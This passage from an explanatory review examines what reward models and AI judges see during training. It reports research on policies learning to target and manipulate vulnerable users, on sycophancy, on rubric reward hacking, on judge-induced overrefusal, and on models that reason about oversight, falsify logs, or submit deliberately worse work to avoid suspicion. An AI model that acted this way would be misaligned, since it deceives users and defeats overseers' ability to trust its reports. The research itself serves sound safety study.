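The average difference of 0.24 has little effect on training, because training normally compares a response only with other responses to the same request. It would matter if a developer compared scores between users, for example by discarding every conversation below a fixed score. The last two rows are more worrying. Responses gained an extra 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender when the reward model scored them with the identity the policy had written them for. The reward model therefore rewards the policy for writing differently for each group,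 even in cooking instructions.

Demir and colleagues confirmed this by training a small Qwen model against the reward model. The Qwen model's responses became more helpful overall, but its treatment of the two groups diverged. They then swapped words such as "he" and "she", scored the responses written for both groups against a single version of the request, and added a penalty to the reward for a difference between the groups' average scores. With the penalty, the model kept most of its gain in helpfulness, and the bias still grew, but more slowly.

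Judges can also react to a label describing the author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 topics, then had each model rate how far it agreed with every statement. Each model rated each statement ten times, once with no source and nine times with a label such as "a person", "a person from China" or the name of a language model, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Without a label, the models' average agreement was above 90%.

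The label "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Compared with the unlabelled condition, agreement from the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner fell by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, it also fell by 14.2 points for Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.5-point fall was not statistically significant. DeepSeek Reasoner gave one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when the label was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The same label slightly raised its agreement on the war in Gaza. These results show that a label can change what a judge looks for, but they measure agreement rather than quality, so they don't directly predict how a judge would score an essay.

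A swap test may miss a bias because of its format. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compares four recent audits of decision models, which choose from a list of options. In one, swapping pronouns shifted verdicts about pairs of occupations by 1% to 18%. Another found no demographic effect in 150 scenarios, partly because the model could choose "don't know". A third removed that option, and the model gave confident, stereotyped answers where it had abstained. Letting an AI judge declare a tie could hide a bias in the same way.

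### Learning which users to exploit

The risk changes when users' own ratings become the reward, because a deployed assistant may know a lot about the person rating it and could learn to mislead that person in particular. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on misleading people, the policy knew nothing about the individual rater, so it could only learn tricks that worked on raters in general.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on ratings from a second language model that played the users. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. In one setting, users discussed problems such as gambling, smoking or violent impulses with a chatbot therapist, which could read a stored profile of each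 user. Most users were independent and rewarded sound advice, while the others were easily led and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them.

Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the policy learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

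A short calculation explains why such a small minority is enough. Suppose that encouraging a harmful habit gains one point from a vulnerable user and loses one point from anyone else. A policy that cannot tell users apart would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage the behaviour. A policy that recognises the vulnerable users gains a point from each of them and loses nothing elsewhere. The other 98% of users cannot correct it, because it behaves well with them. More generally, encouragement pays when

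p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

where p is the probability, given everything the policy has seen, that this user is vulnerable. A detailed profile helps the policy because it pushes p close to 0 or 1.

Deleting the profile did not stop the policy from targeting vulnerable users, who made up half of all users in the follow-up experiments. In the version without a profile, all users began with the same kind of message, so the policy had to rely on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Another version kept the profile, but the only clue was the user's favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The policy learned to exploit this clue faster than it had learned to exploit descriptions of users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained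 model more careful at first.

They tried two main remedies. Mixing in conversations from safety datasets, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, though no version worked best in every setting. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model had originally learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, but with the judge in place it learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge didn't prevent this, even though it could see the error and had explicit instructions to treat hiding it as deception.

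The researchers simulated the users and decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies, so the study shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how common the feedback is. The result is still a reason to be careful with personalised reward models. If a user has always approved of encouragement to gamble, a model fitted to their ratings will correctly predict that they would approve of more, so predicting their approval more accurately would make the reward worse.

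### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related problem in April 2025, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

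In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2 May 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

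The role of memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about a user, is less certain. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The incident is therefore much better evidence about the danger of rewarding users' approval than of storing information about them.

Several checks could have stopped the release. OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users given the new model seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway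 because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a launch and to let behavioural problems block one, even when the A/B results look good. It also offered more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, arguing that a single default cannot suit everyone. Offering this choice is largely consistent with the first promise, because a user who chooses a blunt personality has stated a preference, and the developer doesn't have to infer one from which replies earned a thumbs-up. But if each user's live ratings also shape the replies that user receives, as OpenAI proposed, the model could become sycophantic again, in a way tailored to each user.

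### Needs, groups and opinions

Much of the disagreement about whether an evaluator should know who the user is comes from treating all facts about the user alike. An evaluator may learn that a user has a nut allergy, is a woman and thinks vaccines are dangerous, and each fact should affect the score differently.

| Fact about the user | Example request | How it should affect the score |
|---|---|---|
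| A need that bears on the task | A recipe for someone with a nut allergy | A recipe with nuts fails |
| Expertise | An explanation of a drug for a nurse | The right level of detail changes, but the facts don't |
| Group membership | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | No effect |
| An opinion | A question from someone who thinks vaccines are dangerous | The reply should address the concern, but the correct answer stays the same |

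Demir and colleagues sorted 2,582 pairs of requests by whether changing a person's race or gender should change the substance of the answer. It should not have in 1,737 pairs. It should have in 379, for example because the user wanted a list of notable female filmmakers or because the change affected a medical risk. Either approach was reasonable in the other 466, such as a request for advice before a blind date. A language model assigned the labels under a policy written with domain experts, and the researchers acknowledge that the labels involve contestable judgments. The proportions also depend on which requests they collected. Even so, the exercise shows that a developer can decide case by case and does not need a single rule for race or gender.

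Group membership often stands in for a more specific fact. In the Pell Grant example, the evaluator needs to know the family's income, and guessing it from race or neighbourhood would misjudge many students. Giving the evaluator the specific fact leaves less room for stereotypes. It also protects users from a policy that assumes they are less competent. Demir and colleagues' criteria for equal treatment include whether a response assumes the same competence of everyone.

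Expertise is a partial exception, because users can overstate it. A user who claims to be a nurse may deserve a more technical explanation, but the evaluator should not accept a wrong dosage just because the user seems confident.

Users' opinions are the hardest information to handle because they are often part of the request. Demir and colleagues cite earlier work in which preference models favoured responses that matched users' stated views. Williams and colleagues found in experiments that a policy trained on users' ratings learned to agree strongly with the users' politics, however extreme. A developer could score accuracy with the opinion removed, then restore it to score relevance and tone. The developer can check the result with a swap test, in which reversing the user's opinion should leave the accuracy score unchanged.

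### When the writing gives the user away

Even if the developer deletes the profile and every explicit mention of race, gender or nationality, the evaluator can still see how the user writes. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The study converted 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, along with a better and a worse response to each, using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

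All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant. In the PIN example, one model preferred a refusal when the text was in mainstream English and a reply that supplied a PIN when it was in the dialect. The models were given no information about the user. The researchers think the shortage of African American Language in preference datasets may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

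Their other results are less clear. When they compared two versions of the same response, all the models scored mainstream English higher, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. They also compared 2,365 texts originally written or spoken in the dialect with mainstream versions. On these, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. Most of these texts were social media posts with no prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model. Still, the difference between the two tests suggests that the models may have penalised awkward conversions as well as the dialect itself. Speakers had rated the naturalness of one set of conversions at only 3 out of 5. The accuracy figures also come from converted text, so they may overstate the problem.

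When the prompt was in the dialect, every model preferred a reply in mainstream English. This may not be a mistake. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used the dialect less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English. An evaluator that rewarded replies in the user's apparent dialect would be inferring a preference from group membership, and the inference would be wrong for many users.

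A developer could rewrite each message in standard English before the evaluator reads it. This might recover some accuracy, but it could lose details, and the evaluator could no longer tell whether the reply suited the user's writing style. Other clues to who the user is, such as a name, a workplace or a favourite colour, would remain. The policy would still see the original message and could still treat users differently.

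Since identity is difficult to remove, it makes sense to train evaluators to ignore it where it's irrelevant. Kumar and colleagues' random prefixes do this for explicit statements of identity. Demir and colleagues' method covers words such as "black" and "she", but not names or dialect, so a developer would need additional pairs for those. The developer also needs test cases in which the identity is known, to check whether the training has worked. Deleting every record of who the users are would make bias harder to find, and the evaluator could still pick up on identity.

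## Rubrics and answer keys that only the evaluator sees

An evaluator may also receive information that the policy doesn't, such as the correct answer or the scoring rules. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a way of training reasoning models to follow its safety rules. During reinforcement learning, the grader receives these rules along with the response it scores, but the policy has to respond without them.

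### Learning the rules by heart

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes two stages of training, starting from a helpful model with no safety training. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples. To create them, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request along with the safety specification, the written rules for that kind of request, and records its answer and its reasoning, which refers to the rules. A judge with access to the specification then filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts, so the model in training has to recall the rules.

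The second stage is reinforcement learning. The policy writes its own responses, and the same judge scores them against the specification.

| Stage | What the policy has | What the judge has |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests, with reasoning and answers to imitate | Request, reasoning, answer and specification |
| Reinforcement learning | The request and what it remembers of the rules | Request, final answer and specification |

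According to an explainer by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the second stage hides the reasoning because a model penalised for its reasoning may learn to conceal it, as OpenAI's coding agent later did. The first stage carries less of this risk because the judge chooses among examples that a model has already written, and that model doesn't learn from the verdicts, so it can't adapt its reasoning to the judge. The judge could still filter out examples with candid reasoning, but this filtering happens only once.

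OpenAI contrasts this method with RLHF and with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having an AI apply written principles. Those two methods use the rules only to produce labels, so the model must infer the rules from examples. OpenAI argues that this takes more data and that the model learns the boundaries less precisely. In one example, a user encoded a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple cipher. OpenAI's o1 decoded the message, recalled the rule against helping people break the law, and refused. o1 also resisted attempts to bypass its rules better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from what the grader saw.

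GPT-5's safety training kept both stages and the same restriction on the grader. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models, for safety and for helpfulness, which see only the prompt and the final response. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, and

reward = helpfulness × safety

A helpful answer that seriously violates the rules scores 1 × 0 = 0. A safe refusal that suggests useful alternatives might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while a bare refusal might score 0.1.

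The main change was to what the policy was rewarded for. Earlier training had taught models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a more suspicious wording of the same question. The new reward concentrates on what the response would help someone do, because a grader can see that but can't see the user's intent. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this made answers to ambiguous requests safer, while answers to openly malicious ones stayed about as safe as before. OpenAI still aims to keep reasoning away from graders, although it has accidentally exposed reasoning to them.

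### What passes from the grader to the policy

When no answer key exists, developers often use an AI judge as the reward and hope that the policy will learn from its knowledge. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested whether this happens in 814 reinforcement learning runs. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions, and they tested the policy on about 750 others.

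One grader was a program that compared the answer with a key. Five were open models about the same size as the policies, and they graded without the key. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, without the key, and gave the key to one of the small judges, Qwen3.5-9B.

Yue and Vance tested whether the policy had learned anything from the grader's knowledge by comparing it with a simple baseline, in which the untrained model samples 32 answers to each question and abstains where they agree least. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on a 100-point scale. Those trained by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it and those trained by the judge with the key scored 1.0 above, but both gains could be due to chance. By another measure, the graders' knowledge accounted for only about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

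This is probably because a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and the grader isn't available when the policy faces a new question. The policy can use its own confidence, and training taught it to do in one attempt what would otherwise take 32 samples and a vote.

The effect of mistaken approval didn't carry over much to new questions either. In one test, the researchers made a grader accept an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for the policy to learn. By the end of training, the policy had memorised which wrong answers to the training questions the grader accepted. The grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to those questions, but only 35% or 36% of its wrong answers to new ones.

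Judgments about a whole kind of question did spread. At their default setting, the small judges were too lenient for the policy to learn when to abstain. The Qwen judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. The researchers therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only the 35% of answers they rated most likely to be correct. The Qwen judge's cut-off was then above 98%, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being right.

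The training set included 12 questions about capitals of former states that Llama answered correctly, and this judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former capitals it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. It still answered questions about Kazakhstan and the United States. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so training had not removed the knowledge.

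The table gives Llama's results on PopQA, the set of questions that included the capitals. A score of 100 means every answer was right, and saying "I don't know" every time would score 50.

| Grader used in training | Score on new questions | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no key | 84.2 | 0% |
| Qwen judge with the key | 85.9 | 0% |
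| Qwen judge, no key, default setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, no key, strictest setting | 69.0 | 98% |

Strictness explains part of this. When the researchers added random rejections to the answer key until Llama abstained equally often, it refused 50% of the former capitals. To isolate the effect of the 12 training answers, they copied another strict judge's verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those 12. Llama refused 31% of the unseen former capitals when the grader accepted all 12, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all 12. With a more lenient grader that accepted as many answers as the key did, refusals ranged from 5% to 90%.

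The policy also applied a broader rule than the judge did. Llama refused between 62% and 95% of the former-capital questions whose answers its own judge would have accepted. Overall accuracy and the overall abstention rate don't show this, because the policy refuses less in other categories. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same correct answers. Yue and Vance recommend checking before training which kinds of correct answer a judge tends to reject, and counting refusals by category afterwards.

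This evidence comes from small models and short answers. In a task about refusing requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster in categories, so it is unclear whether the same thing happens in safety training. But for factual questions, showing a judge the answer key seems to help mainly by stopping it from rejecting correct answers.

### When the key is wrong

An answer key can cause the same trouble if it rejects correct answers. On NQ-open, another question set in the study, the program accepted only answers that matched a short reference text, and it rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions and scored 59.8, slightly below the untrained model's 61.1. In four of six runs, Qwen2.5-7B learned to say "I don't know" to everything. When the researchers forced them to answer, those four models were right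 4% of the time, compared with 26% before training, so in this case the models had lost knowledge as well.

Showing the same references to a judge worked better than matching the text. Llama scored 65.1 with the judge, presumably because it could recognise a correct answer in different words. But one of the two Qwen2.5-7B runs with this judge also ended in blanket refusal.

These references were mostly too narrow, but a reference can also be wrong, in which case it rewards a mistake and rejects the correct answer. The experiment with arbitrary approval suggests that the policy would memorise the mistake for that question and seldom repeat it elsewhere. Rejecting correct answers could do more damage if the rejections are concentrated on one subject. For example, an out-of-date key would reject correct answers about who currently holds an office, and the policy might learn to refuse all such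 questions. A judge that detects the error could overrule the key, but a judge instructed to trust the key would repeat the error.

A developer with no reliable key or judge can use agreement among the policy's own answers. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per training question from the untrained model and treated an answer as correct if at least 20 samples agreed on it. If no answer reached 20, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method did about as well as training with the answer key, scoring 0.2 points lower on average, and Llama lost only 11% of the former capitals. Training with the judge that had the key scored 3.1 points higher than this method. The method worked badly where the model was overconfident, so the developer still needs some labelled questions to choose the agreement threshold.

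### Hiding part of the rubric from the reward

Requests for medical advice or an explanation of a scientific field have no single right answer, so developers often give the judge a rubric for each prompt. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is those criteria's share of the rubric's total weight. The policy can learn what the rubric contains without seeing it, because the same criteria earn reward at every step. Many criteria are also generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted list can earn reward on thousands of prompts.

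*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this harder by leaving a random part of the rubric, usually 30% or 50%, out of the reward at each training step. The judge still sees and grades every criterion, but the policy can't rely on any one of them counting toward the reward. All 16 responses to a prompt share the same remaining criteria, because training compares their rewards, and the comparison would be meaningless if the criteria differed.

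On average, this doesn't change which response is ahead. It adds noise, and adds more of it when the lead depends on a single criterion. If dropout removes each criterion with probability f, then one response's lead over another has

average = (1 − f) × full lead

variance = f(1 − f) × Σ w²

where the sum runs over the weights w of the criteria on which the two responses differ. Suppose one response leads by four points because of one heavily weighted criterion, and another leads by four because it does better on four criteria worth one point each. With f at 0.5, both leads average two points. The standard deviation is two points in the first case and one in the second, so training gets a less consistent signal about the single-criterion trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation.

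The experiment used two judges to measure reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge at 20 times the price, was used only for checking. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions with the full rubric. A gap between their scores is weak evidence of reward hacking by itself, because one judge may simply be more generous. One judge's scores rising while the other's fall is stronger evidence, because a constant difference in generosity can't explain it.

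In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. The table compares this model's results with and without dropout, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

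| Share of rubric dropped | Medical: stronger judge's score | Medical: criteria only the training judge accepted | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: criteria only the training judge accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The gains were largest on criteria that required substance. With 50% dropout, the model met 44.0% of the medical criteria about considering the patient's context, compared with 31.3% without dropout. Smaller models also benefited from at least one level of dropout in each subject, though the better level varied. Dropping 60% of the medical rubric gave slightly worse results than dropping none of it, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

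The method works less well when a rubric states the same requirement twice. If it drops each criterion independently half the time, it drops both copies only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to half, and it improved the results at every model size in both subjects.

Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. In the science run, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. The comparison uses only one run per condition, and the stronger judge can be wrong. Still, dropout requires no extra judge calls, and developers can use a stronger judge that never affects the reward to notice when they should stop training.

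### What the policy believes about its grader

A policy can exploit a rubric without knowing that a grader exists, but a more capable policy may form beliefs about its grader and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on such beliefs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves like a well-intentioned one, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

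Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and papers. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been less reliable, because a model may disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast between user and grader as a test and sided with the user.

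Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The models were checkpoints from OpenAI's o3 training run, taken before any safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
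| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, probably because they made honesty more prominent. This is largely not a problem when comparing the two copies, since both were given documents about honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the measure for any behaviour f, such as using one coding style instead of another:

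grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are reversed

In coding tests, this gap tended to grow during o3's training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. A model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers also trained models to favour the user, the grader or the leadership, and on a set of short Python tasks the measure correctly identified which one each model favoured. This result makes the measure more credible as a way to tell whom a model is trying to satisfy.

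Some models also reason openly about what their evaluators can see. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya define metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's own story. In one test, a late o3 checkpoint had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered ignoring them because its reasoning was internal, but decided to obey after noting that an observer would see it run the code. In another test, the model had to give a safety board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. It reasoned that the board couldn't check the copy, so it could lie, but also considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two versions.

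Reasoning about oversight became more common during o3's training, even on tasks where the model reasoned about as much overall as before. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no alignment tasks. Even so, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high in many of these tests.

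Later safety training had mixed effects. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid a consequence | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The first result may mean that the model learned to behave well for the right reasons, or that it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Reviewers also confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agent and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. The rates in the tests were much higher, but the tests were designed to provoke metagaming, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in everyday use. OpenAI continues to track the problem, and its *GPT-6 Astra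 System Card* (September 2026) has a section on it.

A policy may also disguise what it has done if it infers that a hidden check is likely. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct labels without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A developer who looked only for implausibly good scores would have missed this incident.

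### Secret or published criteria

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, partly so that more people can understand and help shape AI (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests based on it. Publishing a standard lets outsiders check a model against it. It also lets a developer train a model to do well on the standard's most obvious tests, and a reward-seeking model could use the text to work out what a grader will reward.

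But keeping criteria secret only partly protects them, because a policy can infer them from its rewards. Yang and colleagues' policies learned to satisfy generic criteria without being shown the rubric, and Llama inferred a judge's distrust of former states from 11 rejections. A policy may also infer a cruder rule than the real criterion, as Llama's refusals showed. Even a well-meaning policy may have to guess about the grader. If a hidden rubric requires answers to state uncertainty in a particular way, an honest answer may lose points for reasons the policy can't discover.

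This is a reason to tell the policy the general standard, as deliberative alignment does, while hiding the particular answers and test cases. Yan and Hewitt's experiment also supports sharing the standard, since models given a description of what the reward favoured wrote more informative reasoning. For rubrics, selecting items from the list unpredictably may protect the reward better than keeping the list secret.

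Publishing a standard helps only if the grader rewards following it. In the promise-keeping test, the late checkpoint usually broke its promise when it believed the leadership wanted honesty but the grader rewarded completion. A policy like that would learn more from its rewards than from the published document. Hidden tests can reveal the mismatch, but developers need new tests after training on the failures they find, because the policy may have learned only when to expect a test.

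## Whether the evaluator should see how things turned out

Rubrics and answer keys exist before the policy responds, but the consequences of a response come later. To show them to an evaluator, a developer has to wait for them or simulate them. Two papers from January 2025 took opposite positions on whether evaluators should see consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had evaluators rate advice after seeing its simulated consequences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) kept later outcomes out of the reward and scored each step by an overseer's forecast of its value.

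### Rating advice after the purchase

People usually rate an assistant as soon as the conversation ends. If they asked for advice, they don't yet know how good it was, so their rating depends on how well they expect things to go. The assistant can influence that expectation. This problem resembles the deceptive inflation in the installation example, except that the evaluator lacks information about the future instead of the past.

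Liang and colleagues studied this with a simulated shop. A customer is choosing between three products and needs one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer can't see the features, so they have to ask the chatbot before buying one product or leaving. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and compared the service from two such chatbots. These comparisons supplied the training signal.

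The researchers could also calculate how much the customer really benefited:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper of the two scored 1, and buying the other scored 0.77. A third cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third one also had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

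The only change in the hindsight version was that the evaluator learned whether the purchase had met the customer's requirement before it compared the chatbots. The table gives results for chatbots based on Llama-2-7B and trained with either PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Training method | What the evaluator saw | Satisfaction | True benefit |
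|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | The conversation and the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | The conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | The conversation and the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they were almost perfectly satisfied. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses.

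They then tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, each with a separate group of 100 people. Participants rated their chatbot straight after the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and chose whether to keep it, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
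| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. The participants chose between prepared questions, read replies generated in advance and spent none of their own money, so the study is weak evidence of how large the difference would be in a real shop.

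The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. When the chatbot's own small model generated them instead of the 70-billion-parameter model, the true benefit under PPO was still 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes are independent of what the chatbot tells the customer, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot therefore can't get a better rating by making the simulator predict better outcomes. But a simulator that consistently overrated cheap televisions would still train the chatbot to recommend them.

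The evaluator also has to see far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps after the advice, the remaining error in comparing two courses of action is at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. In the shop, one step reveals nearly everything. Advice about a career would take much longer to assess.

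Even in the shop, the chatbot learned to exploit what the evaluator still couldn't see. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and found that it had the racks, but never learned that a cheaper model had them too. This purchase scores 0.81, which is better than buying a dishwasher without the racks, but the chatbot still withheld information to get the sale. The researchers also tried oracle hindsight, which reveals the full set of information, and it aligned satisfaction more closely with true benefit.

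### Scoring a step before its result is known

A different weakness of outcome ratings is that they reward any way of getting a good measured outcome, including interfering with the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind were mainly concerned with hacks that take several steps, in which an early action seems harmless and is useful only later. A human overseer may not recognise such a plan even with the whole record.

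Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages these plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow it. At step t, it looks for the action that maximises

r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces all the later terms with a single forecast:

r_t + approval_t

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. The policy can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer already considers useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this objective, the policy has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a poor action sound promising.

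They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

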